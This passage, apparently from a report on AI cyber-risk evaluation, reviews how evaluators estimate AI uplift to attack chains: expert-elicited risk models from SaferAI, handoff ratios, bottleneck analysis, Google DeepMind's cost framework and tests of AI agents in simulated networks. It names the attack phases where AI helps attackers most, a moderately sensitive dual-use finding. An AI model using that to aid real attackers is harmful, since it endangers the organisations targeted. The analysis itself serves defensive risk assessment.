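A rising hazard would be consistent with errors building up over a task, and would mean that extrapolating from success on short pieces of work overestimates success on long ones. But Zhao's results depend on assumptions that the data can't verify, including that a long task is no riskier per minute, on average, than a short one. The results would also look the same if difficulty grew faster than the time a human needs. Zhao proposes resolving this by cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly. Testers could cut an attack chain off at its handoffs to show how the risk of failure changes within a stage and from one domain to the next.

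## Risk models built on expert estimates

Testing an attack chain in parts, split at its handoffs, takes fewer resources, but evaluators still need many runs of each part, and they can't run some parts at all. For example, they can't stage a hundred extortion attempts to measure how often criminal groups succeed at extorting companies. In such cases, they ask experts to estimate the probabilities and put the estimates into a model of the chain.

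The approach comes from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to do the same for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### Nine scenarios and one equation

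Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine attack scenarios for SaferAI. The scenarios range from deceptive emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The team favoured common and realistic attacks, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

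Every model calculates risk in the same way:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per successful attack

Expected damage is the product of four factors, so small increases in each compound. If AI raised every factor by 20 percent, expected damage would roughly double (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07).

To estimate P(success), the team divided each attack using the 14 ATT&CK tactics. The team included a tactic in a model only if failing at it would stop the attack. They split some tactics further into techniques and marked whether the attacker needs all of them, can try several, or must commit to one.

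Murray and colleagues next estimated a baseline, the risk when attackers make negligible use of AI. They used incident data, mostly from the years before attackers widely adopted AI, and had a cybersecurity expert review each model. To test whether such reviews involved real scrutiny, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer and the false values may have been easy to spot.

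The models need a measure of how capable the attackers' AI is. The team used two benchmarks: Cybench's hacking puzzles and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. It ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five from each benchmark. For each factor in the equation, experts imagined an AI that reliably solves tasks up to a given difficulty and fails at most harder ones, then estimated the factor for attackers with full access to that AI.

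### Collecting and combining the estimates

Murray and colleagues collected these estimates with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and answer again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Experienced forecasters led the discussion, which was meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts did not have to agree.

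Collecting the experts' estimates was a lot of work. The model of ransomware against small companies has ten factors, so estimating them at five levels of AI capability required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, in two rounds. The nine experts therefore covered only that scenario. For the others, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

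The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. Here the benchmark scores come first, the factors depend on the scores, and the total damage depends on the factors. The team then used Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing random values many times to see how the result varies:

1. Choose one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for each factor from a distribution fitted to that expert's estimates.
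3. Multiply the values to get the annual damage.
4. Repeat, and look at the spread of the results.

Taking all the values from one expert at a time, rather than averaging the experts first, can change the result. Suppose one expert gives each of two tactics a 0.9 chance of success and another gives each 0.3. Multiplying each expert's own estimates gives a 0.81 and a 0.09 chance that both tactics succeed, which average 0.45. Averaging the experts first gives 0.6 for each tactic and 0.36 for both. For the same reason, multiplying average success rates underestimates the chance that both tactics succeed when attackers differ in skill.

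Sampling also handles lopsided estimates. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the team used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of attempts is 10 a year and the limits are 5 and 100, the mean is about 24. The small chance of a very high number more than doubles the expected value.

### What the experts' probabilities include

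The experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic, given success at the previous tactic and a certain benchmark score. By the chain rule, the product of these conditional probabilities is the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

Unlike rates from separate tests, expert estimates can account for the skill of the attackers who reach a given tactic and for what is lost between one tactic and the next. An expert who accounts for both is estimating a chained success rate.

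But an expert could read "given that the previous tactic succeeded" as a clean success and estimate an isolated rate instead. For the intrusion in the four-stage example, the expert would then answer 60 percent rather than 24, and the number alone wouldn't show which rate they had estimated.

Even a perfect estimate of the chained rate would combine two factors that AI can affect separately, the isolated rate and the handoff ratio. An AI that raised the intrusion's isolated rate from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise its chained rate from 0.24 to 0.36, and so would one that raised the handoff ratio from 0.4 to 0.6. A better score on hacking puzzles is evidence mainly of a higher isolated rate. SaferAI's models assign probabilities to tactics and techniques, but not to the integration work between them.

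The models also treat every tactic as either a success or a failure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores partial success, such as getting into a network but leaving traces that make a later tactic harder. For example, some of their models give the two preparatory tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, a 100 percent chance of success because an attack doesn't begin until they are complete. Good preparation still helps, so experts have to allow for it in their estimates of later tactics. As a result, an improvement in what one tactic passes to the next appears in the model as greater skill at the later tactic.

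Murray and colleagues argue that it is enough to condition each tactic's probability on the previous tactic alone, because the attack needs every tactic to succeed. However, the order of the tactics in the calculation need not match their order in the attack, and one probability can cover several uses of the same tactic. The "previous tactic" may therefore not be the one whose output the attacker is using. Conditioning on it alone is safe in an ordered chain, but not necessarily when the two orders differ.

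Most of these tactics lie within network intrusion, so the transitions between them are not handoffs between domains. In the scenario about stolen access, one criminal does supply another. The seller's work ends when the stolen credentials are on the market, but much of the harm comes when a buyer uses them. Murray and colleagues modelled the seller in detail and the buyer only roughly. They suggest linking this model to the ransomware model in future, which would require estimating how often the seller's credentials are good enough for the buyer.

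Breaking the attack into finer steps wouldn't necessarily help. Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that when experts estimate very narrow steps, each may imagine a different way of carrying them out, and the combined estimates may not describe any coherent attack. It would be simpler to ask each expert for two estimates at every important handoff, one assuming a correct input and one assuming a typical real input. The ratio of the two would be an estimated handoff ratio, which testers could later compare with a measured one.

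### Results for the nine scenarios

The team ran the risk models at two levels of AI capability. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best scores the team used were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. At that level, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and increased most in amateur phishing. The second level was an AI that could reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks, and the estimates were much higher than at the first level. The strongest AI models now solve practically all of Cybench, so the second level is now the better guide for factors tied to that benchmark.

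The seven-out-of-nine result may overstate how broadly AI helps attackers, because the team left out scenarios in which it expected little effect. The result also depends heavily on the simulated experts, which provided the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found a second cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. This can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline for attempts is the lopsided estimate above, with a mean of 24. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value from 10 to 12 but sets the limits at 8 and 20, the mean falls to about 13. At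 least part of the apparent benefit to defenders is therefore an artefact of how the ranges were set.

None of the four factors in the equation was the main driver across all scenarios. To compare tactics, the team divided the credit for the change in P(success) using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Because the model multiplies its factors, each tactic's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one. A tactic that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a credit of ln 2, or 0.69, and one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 gets ln 1.2, or 0.18, so the first gets 79 percent of their combined credit.

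In their summary, Murray and colleagues name Initial Access, Execution (running the attacker's code) and Impact (causing the damage) as the tactics with the most uplift. Their detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation (gaining wider permissions). The pattern was inconsistent, and in some scenarios the estimated chance of success at Initial Access fell. The ranking also depends on how the model was built and which estimates the team collected. Reconnaissance can't show any uplift because the model fixes its chance of success at 100 percent, and the team didn't ask for new estimates of tactics that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.

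The nine human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. They disagreed less about probabilities, which can't go above 1. Among the odd answers, one expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI capability.

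On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and their estimate of the increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of the humans'. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI than for a less capable one. If they were equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, the totals for those scenarios are too low.

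Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first.

### An earlier study of a single step

The method grew out of a smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The study covered only one step in an attack on a large company, creating and deploying malware, and assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 percent. In a two-hour online workshop, experts estimated how that chance would change with help from an AI that could solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty.

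On average, the experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. The organisers had divided the experts into two groups, and the wide range came largely from disagreement between them. The table gives each group's average after discussion, calculated from the published individual estimates.

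| Hardest task the AI can solve, by the fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves difficult problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is "messy" and involves many connected problems, whereas the benchmark tasks are isolated, and that few people know how to use such an AI well. The two groups had the same information about the AI's skills but disagreed about how well those skills would carry over to connected problems. This is close to a disagreement about the handoff ratio, although the experts were discussing a single step within one domain.

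Only three experts in Group A and two in Group B contributed to the last two rows, after the organisers excluded two people who misunderstood the question. The discussion may also have made the groups look more certain than they were. At 244 minutes, one member of Group A raised an estimate from 40 to 55 percent after seeing two colleagues' estimates of 55 and 60 percent. With different colleagues, the expert might have lowered it instead.

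The December models improved on much of this. They cover whole attacks, and the experts had weeks instead of minutes to make their estimates and gave ranges as well as best guesses. But they still had to extrapolate from isolated tasks to connected work.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

Both benchmarks consist of separate tasks, and neither includes deceiving people. Phishing, which depends on deception, had the largest increase of any scenario at the 2025 level, so the estimators had to infer skill at persuasion from skill at hacking. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that benchmarks are better at showing that a capability exists than how likely or harmful its use would be. They recommend designing benchmarks for particular risk scenarios.

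Murray and colleagues accept that trials with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but they argue that such trials are expensive, sometimes impossible, and limited to existing AI systems, while experts can use a benchmark to estimate the effect of a future system. They add that using several benchmarks for one factor multiplies the work, since five levels on each of two benchmarks make 25 combinations. These are good reasons to keep benchmarks in the model, but weaker reasons to exclude other evidence. From the results of long simulated attacks, such as AISI's, experts could at least learn how well an AI connects one step to the next.

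Errors in the estimates may also be correlated. Independent errors partly cancel out, but an error shared by every step compounds. If the two groups in the earlier workshop had disagreed by the same amount (58 percent against 33 percent) on each of four steps, their estimates for all four together would differ by a factor of almost ten. Jackson and colleagues add that an AI's abilities tend to improve together, while most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Modelling these dependencies is laborious, because ten parameters form 45 pairs.

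SaferAI's models deal with some of this. Every factor depends on a benchmark score, so a more capable AI can improve many tactics at once, and sampling one expert at a time keeps an optimistic expert's estimates together. For the rest, Murray and colleagues say they chose simplicity. They could have added common causes to the network or used copulas, functions that link variables without changing each one's distribution. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call copulas flexible but say the right one can be difficult to choose.

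None of these techniques can correct a belief that all the experts share. Touzet and colleagues warn that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure, and a whole panel may have read the same news. Murray and colleagues use several experts and a structured discussion to limit individual bias. These methods work less well for the simulated experts, since all five are the same language model with different instructions. Jackson and colleagues also object that using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is circular.

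The models' detail can make them seem more accurate than the evidence supports. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that complex models were worthwhile with such sparse data, because small changes to poorly founded assumptions could greatly change the result. Murray and other SaferAI staff co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an outside review, but it openly discusses the weaknesses of their approach. One is that nobody can check the models against the catastrophes they describe, because those catastrophes haven't happened.

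Murray and colleagues answer that publishing numbers with their uncertainty lets critics see where they disagree, and that a numerical prediction, unlike a vague warning of "significant" risk, can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't change, its makers have to reconsider. This is a fair defence of using numbers, but the ranges cover only the experts' uncertainty about the factors in the model. They don't cover the possibility that the model has the wrong structure, and the team left out the usual allowance for routes to success that the model doesn't include.

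The team hopes to register predictions before trials of people working with and without AI, then compare those predictions with the results. Jackson and colleagues also recommend using trials to check parts of a model. Such a trial could test how well experts allow for handoffs only if it gave participants the real output of an earlier stage instead of a prepared input.

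## Finding the step that holds the chain back

Once testers have a success rate for every stage and handoff in a chain, they can work out which one limits the attacker most. This bottleneck is the stage or handoff whose improvement would raise full completion most. It may not be the one with the lowest success rate, so testers have to compare how much full completion would rise if each obstacle disappeared.

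In the four-stage example, the full completion rate is the product of four isolated success rates and three handoff ratios. Each row of the table sets one of these seven numbers to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Repair | Value before the repair | Full completion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.2% |
| Perfect fundraising | 0.80 | 7.8% |
| Perfect purchasing | 0.60 | 10.4% |
| Perfect intrusion | 0.60 | 10.4% |
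| Perfect physical effect | 0.75 | 8.3% |
| No loss between fundraising and purchasing | 0.90 | 6.9% |
| No loss between purchasing and intrusion | 0.40 | 15.6% |
| No loss between intrusion and physical effect | 0.80 | 7.8% |

Raising a success rate to 1 divides full completion by the old rate, so raising the lowest rate gives the largest gain. Here the lowest rate is for the handoff between purchasing and intrusion. Single-domain tests would not reveal this, because purchasing and intrusion both succeed 60 percent of the time on prepared inputs. Even a flawless intruder would raise full completion only to 10.4 percent, because the purchaser's output would still be unusable 60 percent of the time. A tester who had only the chained rates would see intrusion at 0.24 and might wrongly conclude that the attacker needs a better intruder.

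This comparison assumes that improving a stage doesn't change its handoff ratio. A much better intruder might also cope with bad purchases, which would raise both numbers. The comparison also assumes that a complete repair is possible. An AI that could raise the worst handoff ratio only from 0.4 to 0.5 would bring full completion to 7.8 percent, less than perfect purchasing would achieve.

### Supplying what is missing

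The most direct test is to remove the obstacle and see how far attempts get. Testers could let each attempt run until it passes the purchasing stage, replace the attacker's purchases with a correct set, and count the completions. In the example, completions would rise from 62 to about 156 per 1,000 attempts.

The result depends on who receives the correct set. If the testers gave it to everyone who had raised the money, including those who would have failed to buy anything, full completion would rise to 28.8 percent (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6). That gain combines the effects of the purchasing stage and the handoff after it, but a careless tester could credit all of it to purchasing.

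In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on AI agents in simulated networks, but supplied a hint instead of a finished output. In their main task, the agent had to find a piece of information, complete some intermediate steps and then use the information again. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, finished only 5 of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failures, it never found the information, so those failures were not due to poor memory. Judging from the logs, it seems to have kept trying to connect to the wrong kind of service.

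To test that explanation, Shao and colleagues generated 92 versions of the task and ran each one three times, once with a message telling the agent which service was which, once with a placebo message of the same length with no useful content, and once with no message. They later repeated the whole experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| | Found the information, with hint | Found it, with placebo | Finished, with hint | Finished, with placebo |
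|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.4% | 65.5% | 94.3% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.1% | 98.9% | 30.8% | 44.0% |

For the older model, finding the information was clearly a bottleneck. Once it had the information, it finished 97.6 percent of the time. The size of the effect is less certain, because the hint's gain was 30 percentage points over the placebo but only about 23 over no message, so the placebo may have distracted the model.

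The newer model found the information in 90 of 91 placebo runs but finished only 40 of them. Its bottleneck was therefore somewhere in the later steps, but the experiment did not establish where. The hint made the model less likely to find the information, for reasons Shao and colleagues couldn't determine, though the difference in finished runs between hint and placebo could be chance. A hint that removes an obstacle for one model can evidently create one for another, so testers can't assume that a repair is harmless for other models.

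Help can locate a bottleneck only if it targets a specific step. The subtask guidance in *Cybench* (2024) covers the whole puzzle, so a higher score with guidance doesn't show which step held the model back.

### Varying the numbers in a model

When nobody can run the chain, analysts can change one probability in a model at a time and recalculate. SaferAI's ranking of tactics by uplift is a version of this. The result depends on the kind of change they choose. If P is full completion and f is one of the numbers multiplied to get it, then

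increase in P = P × (increase in f) / f

Raising any f by 10 percent therefore raises P by 10 percent, so this test can't identify a bottleneck. Adding a fixed amount to one f at a time raises P most when the lowest f is increased. In the example, adding 0.1 to the worst handoff ratio raises full completion to 7.8 percent, while adding 0.1 to fundraising raises it to 7.0 percent. Varying each f across the range that AI could plausibly produce is more informative, but it requires evidence about AI that the chain model doesn't contain.

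*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes a table of success probabilities for each phase of several kinds of attack. It marks lateral movement and exfiltration (copying data out of the network) as bottlenecks where the uplift from AI multiplies through the chain. Uplift at any phase multiplies through the chain, so the multiplication is not evidence that these two phases are bottlenecks. The labels come from earlier research on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network.

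The same table also suggests how wrong such a model can be. For an attack that takes over a company's network, the phase probabilities multiply to 0.084, while results from The Last Ones imply 0.60 for a system at the level of Claude Mythos Preview. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats these as two estimates of the same quantity and uses 0.60 for its main results. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference, since AISI's range has no active defenders. If the gap is an error, one phase could explain it only if the table gives that phase a probability of 0.14 or lower. Otherwise, several of the phase probabilities must be too low, and a ranking based on them could also be wrong.

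### Comparing effort

A stage that an attacker eventually completes may still use up most of the time and money. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues looked for such stages in two simulated network attacks for *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. For each subtask, they recorded how many tokens a model used, how many attempts it made and how long it took. Their score adds up how many standard deviations the model was above the tested models' average on each measure, counting anything below average as zero.

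This score can identify a subtask that is unusually hard for one model. A subtask that is equally hard for every model scores zero for all of them, so the score can miss the worst bottleneck in the chain. It also doesn't cover steps that no agent reached, such as the last three of the ten subtasks in the second attack.

Lohrasbi and colleagues also asked five AI models to judge what held back each agent's best run. In the first attack, when a human expert supplied the plan, the judges mostly blamed badly executed commands. When the agents made their own plans, the judges blamed planning for all four main models. The pattern was roughly reversed in the second attack, where the judges mainly blamed planning and recovery from failure under the expert's plan, and execution under the agents' own plans. The bottleneck therefore seemed to depend on both the target and who made the plan. Lohrasbi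 and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak, because it comes from a few selected runs and they didn't test any of the supposed causes by removing them.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to locate bottlenecks by cost. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or expertise. They compare their method to measuring inflation, in which economists track the price of a basket of ordinary goods. The framework would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves.

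To fill the basket, they analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, along with Google's other data on past incidents. They settled on seven types of attack chain:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which misuses a website's connection to its database
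- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's makers don't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in web pages

The 12,000 cases show where attackers turned to AI, but not whether it helped or whether the attackers would have been stuck at those steps without it. To assess this, Rodriguez and colleagues used detailed reconstructions of past attacks and a survey of ten security experts at Google.

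The survey covered 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to reproduce each phase of an attack without AI. Each expert assessed two attacks and then reviewed or discussed a colleague's estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources.

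| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

Weaponization (preparing the tools for the attack) and reconnaissance (studying the target) were the most common bottlenecks. The average cost of actions on objectives is very high because of one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without that case, the average is $16,500.

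Ten percent is a low threshold for a chain of seven phases. If an attack used its resources evenly, every phase would take about 14 percent and all seven would count as bottlenecks. Estimating what an attacker would gain if a phase took no resources gives a better sense of its importance. If AI eliminated the work of weaponization, the average attack would need 64 percent of its former resources, so an attacker with fixed resources could carry out about 1.6 times as many attacks (1 / 0.64). For reconnaissance, the figure is about 1.2. These gains are useful to an attacker, but reducing the work in one phase wouldn't by itself drastically reduce the resources needed for the whole attack.

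### What the model could do, and the advice to defenders

Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 unpublished challenges that matched the bottlenecks, supplied by Pattern Labs (now Irregular). They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent in operational security (mostly avoiding detection), 30 percent in malware development, 11 percent in gathering information and 6 percent in exploiting flaws. It often made small errors in its commands or repeated minor variations of an approach that wasn't working.

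These scores are now out of date. By 2026, Irregular was reporting that GPT-5.5 had solved every task in its suite of single tasks. When the scores were current, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI would mainly help attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough capabilities. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) qualified this in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, saying that it was true of the models "in isolation".

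The framework's advice to defenders is more durable than the scores. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that defenders map what AI does well onto the phases of an attack and look for gaps in their defences there. They also recommend that security teams who rehearse attacks imitate attackers who use AI in those phases. Defenders can also rate a defence by how much it raises an attacker's costs. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that existing tests neglect evasion and persistence (keeping access to a network), even though AI shows considerable potential in both.

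The evidence for that warning is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model may have scored well on evasion because those challenges required fewer long sequences of exact commands. They also say that evasion matters mainly during installation and command and control, which together took less than 10 percent of the resources in their survey. Help with evasion would therefore save an attacker little money. It could still matter if it made the attack more likely to succeed, which a phase's share of the cost doesn't measure.

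### Whether the costs include handoffs

None of the seven phases is a handoff, and the published costs do not list integration work separately. The experts also received a detailed account of what the real attackers did and achieved in every phase, so they always knew what the previous phase had delivered. They also knew that it had been good enough, because all 13 attacks had worked at least well enough to become case studies. In this respect, their estimates resemble isolated success rates.

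The figures probably include some integration work that was counted as part of another phase. If an attack is divided into seven phases, for example, an expert would most likely count the work of adapting an industrial attack to a particular plant as weaponization. Some of weaponization's share, the largest in the table, could therefore be handoff work, but the averages don't show how much.

The cost of a successful attack also leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. Suppose every attempt at any stage of the four-stage chain costs $10,000. A successful attack then costs $40,000, split equally among the stages, so no stage stands out. But of 1,000 attempts at the whole chain, all 1,000 try fundraising, 800 reach purchasing, 432 reach the intrusion, 104 reach the physical effect and 62 succeed. Including the spending on failures, each success costs about $375,000.

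Fundraising is now the largest expense, and making it free would reduce the cost of a completion to about $215,000. Removing the loss between purchasing and intrusion would reduce it to about $160,000, although the accounts don't list that handoff as an item. The handoff is expensive because it wastes the money already spent on earlier stages. A survey could capture this by asking experts how often they expect to redo a phase because its output was unusable, and what that would cost.

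### Rate-limiting steps

In *Attack Chain Analyses*, the Golden Gate Institute calls DeepMind's work far more comprehensive than its own. But it objects that DeepMind's framework leaves out "softer" skills such as money laundering and doesn't account for how attackers and defenders would react to a change in costs.

The institute asks why criminals who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week don't carry out 2,000. One possible reason is a rate-limiting step, which becomes much harder the more of it attackers do. For example, they may run out of suitable victims. Another is a thermostatic effect, a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as prosecution or better defences. The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if it helps with every rate-limiting step and doesn't help defenders equally, and if there is no important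 thermostatic effect.

The condition about every step makes sense when attackers are limited by how much work they can do. For example, a group might be able to handle 12 purchases, 5 intrusions and 5 physical attacks a year. It could complete the whole chain at most 5 times, and an AI that doubled only its intrusions wouldn't change that maximum. Doubling both intrusions and physical attacks would raise it to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI can now support attackers at several steps of the chain, but by this standard that doesn't establish that attacks will increase much, because a limiting step may not be among them.

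By contrast, if AI doubled the success rate of one stage and the group started the same number of attacks, completed attacks would double even if nothing else improved. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* counts improvements in attack quality like this among the most dangerous, partly because they don't require extra activity that defenders might notice.

Another weakness of the condition is that attackers can reassign staff. If AI took over 40 of the 100 hours that an attack requires, the same staff could carry out about 1.7 times as many attacks, even if the other 60 hours included the limiting step. This gain depends on the people whose time is freed being able to do the remaining work. They often can't when the work is in another domain. A fundraiser, for example, would be little help in a control room. The institute's condition is therefore more convincing for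 chains that cross domains than for those that stay within one.

The institute applied its argument to targeted phishing and marked each step as a bottleneck or not. Its bottlenecks are finding targets, deceiving them, moving through the network, gaining wider permissions and identifying valuable data. Making money from the result is also a bottleneck in some attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues' list for phishing overlaps only partly with this one, because the bottlenecks an analyst finds depend partly on where they end the chain. Their list includes research on the target but stops once the attacker has delivered the malicious message, so it excludes everything that happens inside the network.

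Both lists rest largely on judgement. The institute's forecasts are also out of date, since they start from GPT-4-level AI and treat capable agents as a future development.

### Different attackers, different limits

The bottleneck differs between attackers and can change over time. If a group in the four-stage example could raise money only 20 percent of the time, perfecting its fundraising would multiply its chance of completing the whole chain by 5, while fixing the worst handoff would multiply it by 2.5. A security expert consulted by the Golden Gate Institute said that state attackers are generally limited by their intelligence about a target, not by technical ability, which might limit a ransomware group. An AI system that improves technical ability could therefore remove the main obstacle for criminals but do little for a state.

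Improving the weakest step can also turn other steps into the bottleneck. Once the worst handoff ratio in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.6, purchasing and intrusion limit the attacker as much as the handoff does. If the handoff improves any further, those two stages become the new bottlenecks. Safety assessors who kept testing only the original handoff would then miss the stages that limit the attacker most, as they would have with the two Gemini models.

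Sometimes an attacker can avoid the obstacle, as the North Korean officials who paid in stablecoins did. If another route gave this attacker a 15 percent chance of completing the attack, repairing the handoff would raise the attacker's best chance of success only from 15 to 15.6 percent. Testers should compare the attacker's best route before a repair with the best route after it, which requires looking for routes they didn't plan.

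A stage can also hold the chain back by taking too long. A stage that always succeeds but takes two years won't look like a bottleneck in a table of success rates, yet it could ruin an operation that has to finish within months. Testers can expose such delays by setting a deadline for the whole chain and counting late attempts as failures.

Willingness is harder to test. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* attributes the limited number of attacks on critical infrastructure to restraint by states, and warns that AI may soon allow groups without that restraint to carry out sophisticated attacks. On this account, AI would increase the number of capable attackers without making states less restrained.

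Lower costs can also affect attackers' willingness to attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that organisations with weak security have relied on attackers having too little reason to target them. If attacking a small firm costs slightly more than it would earn, saving money at any stage, even one that attackers already find easy, could make the attack worthwhile. This is an exception to the Golden Gate Institute's view that automating easy steps has little effect.

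*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists the analysis of capability bottlenecks as a future project for the field. It recommends separate analyses for states, criminals, terrorists and hacktivists, updated regularly as attackers and defenders adapt. Some of its writers work for Irregular, which sells security evaluations, but the differences between attackers still support analyzing them separately.

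### When two bottlenecks hide each other

When two handoffs block a chain, testing one repair at a time can miss both. Suppose every other step works, but each of these handoffs stops 95 percent of the attempts that reach it. Only 0.25 percent of attempts then complete the chain. Repairing either handoff raises that to 5 percent, and repairing both raises it to 100 percent. If a tester tries each repair alone in ten runs, each repair has about a 60 percent chance of producing no completions. More than a third of the time, neither repair would appear to help.

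Before trying the hint about services, Shao and colleagues tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash at a later step by giving it back the information it had found earlier. Both runs got far enough to receive their message in only two of five pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, whether or not the message contained the real help. The experiment could not show whether the later step was a problem, because the earlier step had stopped most of the runs.

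Even when both repairs have visible effects, adding their separate gains gives the wrong total. In the four-stage example, removing the loss between purchasing and intrusion adds 9.3 percentage points to full completion, and perfecting the intrusion adds 4.1. These gains sum to 13.4 points, but the two repairs together add 19.7. Expressing the gains as multiples avoids this problem. The first repair multiplies full completion by 2.5 and the second by 1.67, and together they multiply it by 4.17, the product of the separate effects.

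Testers can also score a repair by whether attempts reach the next checkpoint, as Shao and colleagues did, so that a later obstacle doesn't hide the benefit. If they suspect only two obstacles, they can test all four combinations of repaired and unrepaired. The four-stage chain has seven possible obstacles, so testing every combination would take 128. A smaller design starts with everything repaired and puts the obstacles back one at a time, which takes eight combinations. Putting back the worst handoff alone would reduce full completion from 100 to 40 percent, a drop that is easy to see in a few dozen runs.

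## Comparing people with and without AI across a whole chain

When testers supply a missing output, they learn where the chain breaks, but not whether an AI system could have supplied that output. To find out, they can give the AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare how far each group gets through the chain.

A completion rate for people with AI means little without a comparison group working without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten people with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day biology procedure. Four of the five who had help from ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, completed it within two attempts. Two or three of the five who had only the internet also completed it. The paper gives a total of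 three, but the attempts it describes add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. With groups this small, the AI might have contributed a lot or nothing.

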